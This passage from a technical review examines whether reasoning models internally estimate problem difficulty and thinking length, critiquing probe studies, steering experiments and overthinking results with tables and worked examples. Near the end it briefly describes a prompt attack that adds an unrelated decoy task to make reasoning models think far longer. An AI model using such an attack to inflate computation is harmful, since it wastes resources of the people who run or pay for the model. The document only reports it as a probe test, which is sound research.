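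*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) shows that a probe's high accuracy can be misleading. Its probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy at one layer, but differences in task format fully explained the result.

Lee and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that produce the difficulty signal. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer of a language model has a few dozen. In the last layer, they silenced all heads but one, measured how far the remaining head's output pointed along the probe's difficulty direction, and repeated this for every head. They then scored each head by comparing problems rated 9 with problems rated 3. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 responded to easy problems and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 to hard ones. In the R1-distilled model,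 heads 10 to 13 responded to hard problems instead. They found no clear pattern in Llama.

In one test, researchers turned the "easy" attention heads down to a tenth of their strength and doubled the "hard" ones. The difficulty probe's average prediction for problems rated 3 rose from 2.7 to 3.8. But they had chosen the heads for their effect on this same probe, so the result was close to guaranteed.

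The better check uses a new probe, trained on different problems, and compares the chosen heads with random ones. When Lee and colleagues pushed heads towards "easy", the chosen heads lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.65 in the R1-distilled model and 0.27 in Llama, while random heads had almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chosen heads lowered it by 0.14 but random heads lowered it by 0.37, so the chosen heads fail the test in the model where they gave the clearest pattern. Pushing towards "hard" worked only in the R1-distilled model, where other heads with similarly strong activations had a larger effect. Difficulty may be spread over many components, or the probe's direction may be easy to disturb by accident.

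### Does reasoning training create the signal?

If models learned to estimate difficulty because they had to decide how long to think, difficulty probes should work better on reasoning models than on related models. Lugoloobi and Russell's results allow a rough comparison. The table shows the probes' best rank correlations for base models (which only learned to continue text), instruction-tuned models and R1-distilled reasoning models of the same family and size.

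| Family and size | AMC: base | AMC: instruct | AMC: distilled | Codeforces: base | Codeforces: instruct | Codeforces: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

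On AMC, the scores of the base, instruction-tuned and distilled models are indistinguishable. On Codeforces, the instruction-tuned models score about 0.10 higher than the base models on average, and the distilled models score only about 0.01 higher than the instruction-tuned ones. The gain from instruction tuning is hard to interpret because the researchers put every question into a chat template, which base models have seen less often. Still, base models contain most of the signal, even though nobody trained them to think before answering.

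Gjølbye and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, pairing each of six reasoning models (four R1-distilled models, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning) with an instruction-tuned model from the same family. They mainly studied the path that activations trace during the chain of thought. After correcting for length, they found that harder programming problems gave straighter paths in the reasoning models but not in the instruction-tuned ones. They also ran probes on the prompt to check whether difficulty was simply easier to read from the reasoning models' activations from the start.

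A fair comparison needs a difficulty label that doesn't favour either model in a pair. To build one, the researchers ran 32 models several times on each of 500 programming problems, 500 MATH problems and 500 logic puzzles. These were the 11 models in the pairs (two reasoning models shared a baseline) and 21 others, including closed models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then fitted the Rasch model to the number of correct runs by each model on each problem, with the 32 models in place of the students.

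Each type of problem gives 16,000 such counts, which the fit uses to estimate 500 difficulties and 32 abilities. On programming, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has an ability of −0.99, and its baseline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has an ability of −3.28. On a programming problem of difficulty −1, the reasoning model should succeed about half the time and the baseline about 9% of the time.

The scale has some weak points. Every model failed 43 of the programming problems and 30 of the MATH problems in every run, so the data show that these problems are hard but not how hard, and their scores depend on a convention. Gemini 2.5 Pro also received a lower ability estimate in mathematics than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probably because of a problem with extracting its answers. Neither weakness seems to affect the ranking much, since the order of the problems barely changed when the researchers left out any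 one model and refitted the scale, with rank correlations of at least 0.99.

Linear probes on each model's activations at the last prompt token predicted the difficulty of programming problems about equally well for reasoning models and their baselines. The difference in best $R^2$ within each pair was near zero, and its sign varied from pair to pair. The reasoning models were nevertheless far better at solving these problems, and their paths during thinking looked different.

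Probes on activations during the answer, if anything, predicted difficulty better for the baselines. On the logic puzzles, the best $R^2$ was 0.36 to 0.50 for the baselines and 0.16 to 0.33 for the reasoning models. For these probes, the researchers first removed everything that answer length could predict. This may remove more of the difficulty signal in reasoning models, because the length of their answers depends more on difficulty.

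Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that distillation can weaken the signal. Their DeepMath probes fitted R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as well as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but when they applied the same probes to MATH, the rank correlation was 0.25 for the distilled model and 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. From the easiest level of MATH to the hardest, the average prediction rose from 3.3 to 3.9 for the distilled model and from 2.3 to 4.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

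These comparisons used only finished models and linear tests, and five of the six reasoning models in the pairs learned from another model's chains of thought. Reasoning training may still change how a model uses a signal it already had, but the comparisons make it unlikely that the signal arises because a model has learned to think for longer.

### Following the signal during reinforcement learning

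Lugoloobi and Russell also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model they used for steering, on 8,890 of the harder MATH problems. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They saved the model after each of 67 steps and fitted new probes to every copy. The model's accuracy on a 500-problem test set rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43.

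The AMC probes held steady or improved slightly, mainly in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes weakened across the early and middle layers, in places by half. To check whether probe strength and accuracy were related beyond their shared trend over training, they subtracted a linear trend from each and compared the remainders. Copies with stronger AMC probes had higher accuracy ($p < 0.001$), and copies with stronger GSM8K probes had slightly lower accuracy ($p = 0.022$). They conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens the encoding of human-rated difficulty and degrades the encoding of difficulty derived from models' results.

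That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. Accuracy peaked well before the end of training, so subtracting a straight-line trend leaves a bend. If probe strength bent at around the same time, the remainders would correlate even if the two had no connection. Neighbouring copies of the model are also nearly identical, so the 67 points amount to far fewer than 67 independent observations and the $p$-values are too small. The detailed analysis covers one run of one small model, and the problem type still changes along with the label source. The safer finding is that 67 steps of training raised accuracy by more than 11 points without damaging the human-rated signal, which was already there at step 0.

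### Reading difficulty from another model

All the probes so far read models released in 2024 and 2025. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) predict whether a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, will answer correctly without reading its activations. They instead give each question to Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, which reads the prompt but generates no text. They train separate linear probes on its activations at eight layers to predict whether each of five options will answer correctly. The options are DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two GPT-OSS models, with each GPT-OSS model run at two effort settings.

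The predictions contain information about the question. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, Milios and Pal used the predicted chance of success to estimate how much each model's answer would cost. At equal accuracy, choosing models with these estimates cost roughly a third less than assuming a typical cost for every question. On CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, the scout's activations missed much of what made a problem hard. Adding the share of other models that had solved the problem considerably improved predictions of answer length there, but not on another programming set.

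If Qwen3-4B's activations can predict the failures of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, predicting a model's failures from its own activations doesn't show that the model represents its own limits. Both models' activations may just encode features that make a problem hard for most solvers. Zhu and colleagues found that their value network, trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did no better than chance on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two results are compatible because Zhu and colleagues applied the trained network directly to another model's vectors, whose entries have different meanings, while Milios and Pal train a new probe for each model they want to predict.

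To find out how much of the signal is self-knowledge, one would train two probes to predict a model's successes and failures, one from that model's activations and the other from those of an unrelated model of similar size. Only the first probe's advantage over the second would reflect information the model has about itself.

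## Can the thinking length be predicted before thinking starts?

A probe trained on thinking length, instead of difficulty, tests more directly whether a model plans how long it will think. In 2025, Sheng and colleagues used linear probes to predict thinking length on MATH problems before the model had written anything, with a correlation above 0.8. They concluded that reasoning models plan the length of their thinking in advance. However, a predictor that only recognizes the kind of problem could do about as well.

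### The length probe

Sheng and colleagues asked each model to reason step by step and sampled eight answers per problem, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. From the vector at the start-of-thinking token, the probe predicts thinking length. They fitted a separate probe at every layer with Lasso regression, which looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

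Here $y_i$ is the thinking length on problem $i$ and $h_i$ is the activation vector. The first term measures how far the predictions are from the true lengths. The second is a penalty proportional to the total absolute size of the weights, scaled by $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 10. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty, so Lasso sets many weights to exactly zero.

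Four R1-distilled Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B all gave correlations above 0.8. An R1-distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave about 0.84 in its later layers. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model, although all six are open models from 2025 and five are Qwen models.

The correlation rose with depth, which Sheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that planning develops in the later layers. *LARFT* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from probes that predict the length of Qwen2.5-7B's responses at the first generated token. But that work trains models to follow instructions about length, so its probes may be detecting the instruction. A probe that only recognized the type of problem could also improve with depth, because a model needs several layers to work out what a problem is about.

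### How far the problem's level goes

The models think longer on the higher levels of MATH. As an invented example, suppose the five levels have the same number of problems, with mean thinking lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens within each level. A predictor given only the level would always predict that level's mean.

The level means differ from the overall mean of 3,000 by −2,000, −1,000, 0, 1,000 and 2,000, which gives a variance of 2 million. The variance within levels is 1 million. The correlation between the predictor's guesses and the true lengths is therefore

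$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{2 + 1}} \approx 0.82$$

This predictor makes the same guess for every problem in a level, so it can't predict which problems within a level will take longer. Yet its correlation is almost as high as the 0.84 that Sheng and colleagues highlight for an R1-distilled Qwen model.

The meaning of a 0.84 correlation depends on how widely lengths vary within a level. The table keeps the same five means and changes the spread. The last column gives the within-level correlation a probe would need to reach 0.84 overall if it also identified the level perfectly.

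| Standard deviation within each level | Correlation from knowing only the level | Within-level correlation needed for 0.84 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.94 | None: the probe does worse than the level alone |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With a spread of 2,000 tokens, 0.84 would be strong evidence that the probe can tell apart problems of the same level, but with a spread of 1,000 it would be weak evidence. The real levels may predict length less well than in the example, since Gjølbye and colleagues found that they follow difficulty for models only loosely. This would favour the probe. But a probe can use more than the five levels, including the subject, the form of the question and any other feature shared by a group of problems that take long.

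Sheng and colleagues computed a difficulty direction from the differences between difficulty levels and passed it through the length probe. The predicted length was positive in most cases, which they take as a sign that the direction sets thinking length. If the prediction does rise along that direction, we would also expect this from a probe that recognizes difficulty levels.

However, the calculation wrongly includes the probe's constant $b$, which cancels out when we compare two predictions and so isn't part of a direction's effect. For a probe with weights $(300, -100)$ and constant 500, moving along the direction $(-1, 0)$ shortens the predicted length by 300 tokens, but the calculation gives $-300 + 500 = 200$. A positive result therefore doesn't establish that the direction lengthens the prediction. Sheng and colleagues also changed the models' thinking length by steering them along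 the direction, but that experiment tests the direction's effect on the model rather than its effect on the probe's prediction.

### Controls that would separate a plan from recognition

The simplest control is to correlate predictions with true lengths within each level. If two level 5 problems take 4,200 and 6,000 tokens and the level's mean is 5,000, the probe should predict less than 5,000 for the first and more than 5,000 for the second. The level-only predictor fails this test because it predicts the same length for every problem in a level. Splitting the problems by subject as well as level would make the control stricter.

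Another control is to predict thinking length from the prompt's text alone, as Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues did for difficulty. Engineers already build length predictors so that a system serving many users can run short jobs first. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) divides these predictors into those that use the prompt's text, for example with the small language model BERT, and those that use the activations of the model that will answer. *LEAP* (2026) points out that the activations reflect both the text and the model that will generate the answer.

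Only the second part would count as a plan. An advantage over BERT wouldn't be enough to show a plan, because a large reasoning model may simply represent the text better. As with predicting a model's failures, a better comparison would use the activations of an unrelated model of similar size, ideally one that never thinks before answering.

The last control is to test the probe on a new dataset without retraining it. A probe that had only learned which kinds of MATH problem take long would have little basis for predictions about legal questions or logic puzzles. Sheng and colleagues report no correlation for such a test, but they did run one experiment outside mathematics. They took 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general chatbot requests, and altered each with a known attack that makes reasoning models think far longer. The probe predicted significantly longer thinking for the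 altered questions, so it responds to something outside MATH. However, the attack changes the prompt, so a text-only predictor might also detect the difference. The experiment also compares two groups of questions, so it can't show whether the probe ranks ordinary questions correctly.

### Length probes on twelve tasks

A broader test gave much weaker results. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained a probe called Tele-Lens to predict several things about a chain of thought, including its total length, on 12 tasks. Three of the tasks are puzzles generated by a program:

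- Parity asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence.
- Subsum asks for the last digit of the largest sum that can be made from a list without using neighbouring numbers.
- Cycle gives a list of arrows between points and asks whether they lead from one point to another.

The other nine tasks cover mathematics, logic, reading and general knowledge. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on the 12 tasks by reinforcement learning. They treat the second model as a best case for planning because it had practised these tasks and its reasoning was more regular.

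They read the activations at the first tokens of the chain of thought and compared predicted with actual lengths separately for each task. Average lengths vary widely between tasks. Qwen3-32B wrote about 1,700 characters on school arithmetic problems and about 39,000 on problems from a 2025 competition, so a predictor that only recognized the task would appear accurate if the tasks were pooled. Scoring each task separately avoids this problem, much as computing correlations within each difficulty level would on MATH.

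On most tasks the correlations were unstable and often low for both models. The exceptions were Parity and Subsum, where correlations were high for the model trained on the tasks. A model solves these two by working through the sequence one item at a time, so 80 digits take about twice as much writing as 40, and a probe can predict the thinking length from the input length alone. On Cycle, the thinking length depends on how many arrows the model has to follow before it reaches the target or returns to its starting point, which it can't know until it has followed them. The probe did not do well there. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have no reliable internal measure of how long they will think.

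The contrast with Cycle is less clear than it looks, because the number of arrows in a Cycle puzzle partly predicts the number of steps. Each puzzle has 4 to 100 arrows, which form one loop in half of the puzzles and two loops of equal size in the other half. With 40 arrows, the path to the target in a single loop takes 1 to 39 steps, with an average of 20. With two loops of 20, the model returns to its starting point after exactly 20 steps. The best guess is therefore 20 in both cases, or half the number of arrows. Across all puzzle sizes, the correlation between the number of arrows and the number of steps is about 0.77.

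Input length is therefore a useful cue on Cycle too, though a noisier one than on Parity. A probe that scored well below 0.77 would be missing information that is in the prompt, so its low score would be as much a reason to doubt the probe as to doubt the model's ability to plan.

Xu and colleagues also trained probes to predict the final answer. On Parity, the probe's probability for the correct answer stayed near 0.5 until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 0.97. They interpret this as evidence that models plan only a step or so ahead. But Parity shows that a model's thinking length can be predictable even when its answer isn't, so a probe's failure to predict the answer is weak evidence that the model hasn't planned the length.

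### Why the two studies disagree

| | Sheng and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Linear, one per layer | Small nonlinear network, one per layer |
| Trained on | The start-of-thinking token | Tokens from throughout the chain of thought |
| Tested on | The start-of-thinking token | The first tokens of the chain of thought |
| Models | Five Qwen-family reasoning models and one Llama model | Qwen3-32B and a 7B model trained on the tasks |
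| Problems | MATH | 12 tasks, scored separately |
| Length correlation | Above 0.8 | Low on most tasks, high on Parity and Subsum |

The probes' token positions can't explain the disagreement, because the first tokens of the chain come just after the start-of-thinking token and can draw on everything before them. The type of probe can't explain it either, since a nonlinear network can express more than a linear one.

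A probe trained only on first tokens might have done better. To save storage, Xu and colleagues kept only 5% of the tokens in Qwen3-32B's chains for training. If they sampled the tokens evenly, about one chain in twenty contributed its first token. With at most 4,000 training problems per task, first tokens made up no more than 2,400 of the 2.4 million training vectors, or about one in a thousand. The probe therefore learned mostly from the middle of chains, where the activations may contain different clues about length.

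The 7B model may also not be the best case for predicting length. Its average chain length ranged from about 600 to 2,700 characters across the 12 tasks, while Qwen3-32B's ranged from 1,700 to 39,000. If the 7B model's lengths also vary little within a task, most of that variation may be random, and even a model with a perfect plan would give low correlations. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) ran each prompt 20 times and found that the same prompt can produce very different lengths.

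Both studies use MATH, but their results on it aren't directly comparable because Xu and colleagues turned the problems into multiple-choice questions, with wrong options written by GPT-4.1. A model can sometimes test the options instead of solving the problem, which changes how long it needs to think.

Sheng and colleagues' positive result is more secure than Xu and colleagues' negative one, because a probe that fails may be a poor probe. But the positive result covers only one collection of mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues found no general signal for thinking length using a probe trained on many tasks at once, which doesn't rule out weaker or more specialized signals.

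The two results are compatible if probes mainly detect features that correlate with long thinking. On MATH these could be the level and subject, and on Parity the feature is the number of digits. The correlation would drop within tasks where no such feature varies. The models could still have an estimate, because people also judge how long a task will take by recognizing what kind of task it is.

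### Estimating length while the model thinks

*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) argues that if a model can decide when to stop, its internal states must already encode the eventual length. That doesn't follow, because a model that writes until it has checked its answer can stop at the right moment without having encoded the length in advance. The paper also treats estimates based only on the prompt as unreliable, and its method updates the prediction as the model writes.

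Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Fuel Gauge*, also update their estimate, although they describe the method as predicting the length of a chain of thought ahead of time. They hypothesize that the prompt alone is enough to predict the length. Their evidence is that models write longer chains on questions they get wrong more often, but this could happen without an advance estimate.

The method itself doesn't use the prompt alone. At each step of the chain, a network with about 82,000 parameters reads the activations at the last eight tokens, from one layer in the middle of the model. It predicts a "fuel level", which starts at 1 and should fall steadily to 0 at the end of thinking. If a chain will have $N$ tokens, the correct level at token $i$ is

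$$r_i = 1 - \frac{i}{N}$$

The method then fits a straight line, starting at 1, through all the readings so far and extends it until it reaches 0. If the line falls by 0.0002 per token, the estimated length is 5,000 tokens.

At the end of the prompt the fuel level is 1 for every question, so there is no slope to estimate the length from. Early estimates are also sensitive to small errors. In a chain of 5,000 tokens, the correct level at token 100 is 0.98. A reading of 0.97 would give an estimate of about 3,300 tokens, and a reading of 0.99 would give 10,000. At token 2,500, errors of the same size give estimates between 4,900 and 5,100. Fitting a line through many readings averages out random errors, but not an error that shifts them all in the same direction.

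Yang and colleagues used open models from 2025. They trained the network on 200 chains of thought from a general knowledge test, or from a similar test with images for models that accept them. They compared it with two baselines: always guessing the average length, and a "direct" predictor, in which the same network predicts the length instead of the fuel level. The score is the total error divided by the total true length, summed over every token of every chain, so lower is better.

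| Test and model | Average length | Direct predictor | Fuel Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Questions about short videos, Qwen3VL-2B | 3.16 | 9.83 | 0.48 |

Fuel Gauge is clearly the best of the three, but its score includes predictions made near the end of each chain, when the length is easiest to estimate. So the table can't show how accurate the estimates are at the start.

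Of the study's methods, the direct predictor comes closest to testing whether length can be predicted without tracking progress. For Qwen3-8B, it did worse than guessing the average. On the video questions, where chains are much shorter than in the training data, its errors were far larger than the true lengths. The transfer control is meant to catch this problem, since a predictor can learn how long the chains in its training set tend to be without learning anything that applies to other data.

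Fuel Gauge shows that a model's activations change as the end of its thinking approaches. Yang and colleagues model the chain as a process in which each token either ends the thinking or doesn't. If the chance of ending were the same at every step, neither the number of tokens already written nor the activations would help predict how many remained. But for Qwen3-8B on the science questions, the network's fuel readings had about half the error of an estimate based only on the token count and the average chain length.

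A reasoning model's activations may change as it thinks because the model tracks how much work is left, or because the stages of a solution differ, with the problem restated at the start and the answer checked at the end. Neither explanation requires the model to have set a length before it began. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes can read a token's relative position in the chain of thought, but that the signal weakens on longer chains.

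Yang and colleagues also pushed the activations towards higher or lower fuel readings as the model wrote its chain of thought, and thinking length rose or fell almost in proportion. They count this as support for the hypothesis that the prompt is enough to predict length, but an intervention during the chain of thought can only support the existence of a running signal. They could have tested the claim about the prompt by training the direct predictor only on the activations at the last prompt token and comparing it with always guessing the average length.

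## Do models respond to true difficulty or to surface cues?

A probe can predict thinking length by recognizing the kind of problem, and a model could set its thinking length the same way. It might write a lot on olympiad problems because they take a lot of work, or because they resemble problems that had long solutions in its training data. On an ordinary benchmark, both explanations predict the same lengths, since problems that look hard usually are hard. To separate them, researchers can change either a question's appearance or the work it requires, hold the other fixed, and measure whether thinking length changes.

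"Work" here means the reasoning that a correct answer needs, which Caldarella and colleagues measure by the shortest sufficient piece of a chain of thought. A difficult question may need little work, such as one that asks for an obscure date. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compared open Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, and reports that thinking brought almost no benefit on factual questions, however hard they were.

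| Change to the question | Appearance | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1^7$ becomes $1^{2^{235423523}}$ | Much more daunting | The same |
| A Tower of Hanoi puzzle grows from 5 disks to 10 | One number changes | 31 moves become 1,023 |
| A word problem loses a condition | Almost the same | No answer exists |
| A plain question gains an unrelated puzzle | Longer and more technical | Depends on whether the model solves the puzzle |

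### A maze solver trained from scratch

For most language models, nobody knows exactly how much work a problem takes or how closely it resembles the training data. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) controlled both by training their own model to find routes through a 30-by-30 grid in which some cells were walls.

The training examples included step-by-step records, or traces, of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it has reached and repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

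$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and $h(n)$ estimates the moves left by counting the rows and columns to the goal, ignoring walls. The trace has a line for each cell that A\* adds to its list and another for each cell it explores, so the trace's length exactly measures the work A\* does on a maze.

The model had about 380 million parameters and was trained from scratch, only on 500,000 mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm. On 1,000 new mazes of the same type, it found a valid route 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A\*'s were longer.

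The researchers then gave it 100 grids with no walls, and it solved 5. The length of its traces was barely related to the length of A\*'s, and on some of the easiest grids it kept writing until it hit the 32,000-token limit. On mazes from other generators the relationship was loose, and for one type it disappeared. Palod and colleagues conclude that thinking length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, and that the match on familiar mazes comes from approximate recall.

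The results support the claim about distance better than the claim about recall. The 500,000 training mazes are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a model that solves 80% of new mazes has learned something like a procedure. Its traces on those mazes are long because the search is long, so their length reflects the work required, though only for a narrow range of problems.

The open grids are also less trivial than they look. Wilson's algorithm builds mazes with exactly one route between any two points, so the model had never seen an open area. If the goal is 10 rows and 10 columns away in an open grid, every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same value of $f$, so A\* may explore anything from about 21 cells to all 121, depending on how it breaks ties. The model's traces still failed to match the work A\* actually did, but a problem that looks easy to a person can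 take a search algorithm a lot of work.

Results from this small model may not carry over to large ones. It learned by imitating traces, while models such as DeepSeek-R1 also learned from rewards for correct answers. Large models have also seen far more varied data, so few questions are as unfamiliar to them as an open grid was to the maze solver. When a model fails 95 times out of 100, the length of its output may reflect a breakdown in its search more than a response to difficulty.

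The study is best read as showing only that thinking length can follow difficulty closely on familiar problems and not at all on unfamiliar ones. Most benchmark problems probably resemble something in a large model's training data, so a correlation between difficulty and thinking length on benchmarks doesn't rule out this pattern.

### Steps, states and longer input

In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) tested existing models on problems whose structure they could vary. They described each problem as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads symbols one at a time. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state.

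An automaton with two states, even and odd, can check whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s. It starts in the even state, and the five symbols take it through even, even, odd, even and even, so the answer is yes. The run length $N$, or number of steps, is 5, and the number of states $k$ is 2. Checking whether the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 would raise $k$ to 3 and leave $N$ at 5.

The researchers used ten tasks, including following directions on a grid, tracking swapped objects and checking that brackets match. For each combination of $N$ and $k$, they grouped a model's answers by length and called the length with the highest accuracy the critical length. The table shows how strongly this length correlated with steps and states for the six reasoning models they compared, all from 2025.

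| Model | Correlation with steps | Correlation with states |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | −0.88 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| o3-mini | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Across all 11 models, including five that don't think before answering, the averages were 0.80 for steps and 0.23 for states. The values for states ranged from −0.88 to 0.84, so "hardly any effect" describes the group better than individual models. Still, the best length follows the number of steps in every model.

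We would expect this if a model writes out one step after another. More states may make a puzzle more confusing without giving the model more to write. A simple regression on $N$ and $k$ predicted the critical length with an average $R^2$ of 0.65. Keeping only answers near the predicted length raised accuracy by 2.7 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.2 for o3-mini.

However, the critical length isn't the length a model chooses, and it may not be the length needed to solve a problem either. The researchers gave no instructions about length and, where they could, had the model always pick its most probable next token, which normally gives one answer per question. They were therefore mostly comparing short and long answers to different questions, and accuracy could have peaked at the usual length of answers to the easiest ones.

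Problems that take more steps usually also have longer inputs, such as a longer string of brackets or a longer list of swaps, so a model could use input length as a shortcut, as on Parity in the Tele-Lens experiments. In one of the ten tasks, the number of steps and the number of states both equal the number of people in the puzzle, so that task can't separate the two.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) separates the work a problem requires from the text of its prompt more cleanly, using puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so a larger puzzle needs far more moves but hardly any more text in the prompt. Thinking length rose with puzzle size up to a point that varied between models, then fell, although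 the number of moves required kept growing. Accuracy dropped to zero on the largest puzzles.

Longer prompts can't explain the rise in thinking length. The models could be estimating difficulty in advance, since the question states the number of disks, or they could be writing out more moves. The fall is harder to explain as a response to the amount of work required, and the models may have been giving up.

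Newer models show a similar decline in output length on research-level mathematics. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts problems into four levels of solvability and reports the average output of failed attempts. From the easiest level to the hardest, it fell from 79,100 to 54,800 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper suggests that models drop lines of reasoning sooner on harder problems. When successful attempts are included, however, Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more on the hardest level than on the easiest.

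Almost every attempt above the lowest level failed, so these problems were mostly too hard for the models. Thinking length seems to track the amount of work a problem requires only when the model can do that work.

### Daunting numbers in trivial sums

*Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the chain of thought that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote when asked for the value of $1^{2^{235423523}}$. The answer is 1, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The model reaches this answer within a few paragraphs, then checks it more than a dozen times, using logarithms, modular arithmetic, complex numbers and the rules for nested exponents.

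Some of the model's checks come from the enormous exponent, such as whether 1 to an infinite power is undefined and whether a computer would overflow. But most would apply equally well to $1^7$. Wang and colleagues present this as an example of overthinking, not a test of large numbers, and give no matching chain for a small exponent.

Models can write long answers even when a question contains no intimidating number. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used 619 tokens to answer "What is the answer of 1 plus 2?", counting apples, then fingers, then steps along a number line. To isolate the effect of the number, researchers would have to vary only the exponent and sample many answers to each version of the question.

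The same design would work for adding a note that calls an easy problem very hard, or for rewording a school problem in the language of an olympiad. Solving the problem would take the same work, so a consistent difference in thinking length would have to come from the wording.

Long answers to easy questions don't show that a model ignores difficulty. *Think How to Think* (2025) compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, on the easy problems of GSM8K and the harder ones of MATH. The reasoning model's answers were longer by a similar factor on both, around 400%. The paper takes this as a sign that reasoning models spend similar extra resources on easy and hard tasks and fail to perceive complexity. But if the ordinary model already writes more on harder problems, a constant factor adds more tokens to those answers. For example, if it wrote 200 tokens on an easy problem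 and 600 on a hard one, quadrupling both would add 600 tokens to the easy answer and 1,800 to the hard one.

### Questions with a missing premise

In the best-documented manipulation, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted one condition needed for the answer from each of 582 GSM8K problems and 58 MATH problems (*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*). For example, a question that asks how far James runs in a week can't be answered without the length of his sprints. The table gives average response lengths in tokens, including the final answer, for the complete and incomplete versions. GPT-4o, which doesn't think before answering, is included for comparison.

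| Model | GSM8K, complete | GSM8K, incomplete | MATH, complete | MATH, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 3,200 | 7,268 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 3,246 | 9,876 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2,502 | 4,189 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 1,553 | 3,772 |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 472 | 487 |

The reasoning models wrote between 1.7 and 4.4 times as much on the incomplete questions as on the originals. A model that judged difficulty by appearance should have written about as much on both, since the incomplete questions look almost the same and are a little shorter. The extra length doesn't reflect necessary work either, since a good response only has to point out what is missing.

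The simplest explanation is that these models write until they have an answer they accept, and here no such answer exists. The chains of thought fit this explanation. Fan and colleagues split each chain into steps at the blank lines and had GPT-4o judge whether each step questioned the problem. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 questioned the problem in 95.5% of its responses, on average by about the second step. Its responses still averaged 54 steps, and only 16.5% ended by declining to answer or asking for the missing information, compared with 46.9% of GPT-4o's.

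A model can apparently pick up this habit from very little data. After training on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas that can't be evaluated, such as $\ln(a+b)$ with $a$ and $b$ unknown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer answers on GSM8K. It also wrote more on incomplete questions than on complete ones, which it hadn't done before. Fifty examples are unlikely to teach a model to estimate difficulty, but they could teach it a style of writing longer answers.

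None of this shows whether the prompt activations already differ between the complete and incomplete versions of a question. A length probe could test that. If it predicted about the same length for both versions, the extra thinking would have to come from something after the prompt.

### A decoy in the prompt

In one experiment, Sheng and colleagues read the prompt activations after manipulating the prompt. They used an attack that adds an unrelated decoy task to a plain question, which makes the model reason at length while still answering the original question correctly. Their length probe predicted longer thinking for the attacked AlpacaEval questions.

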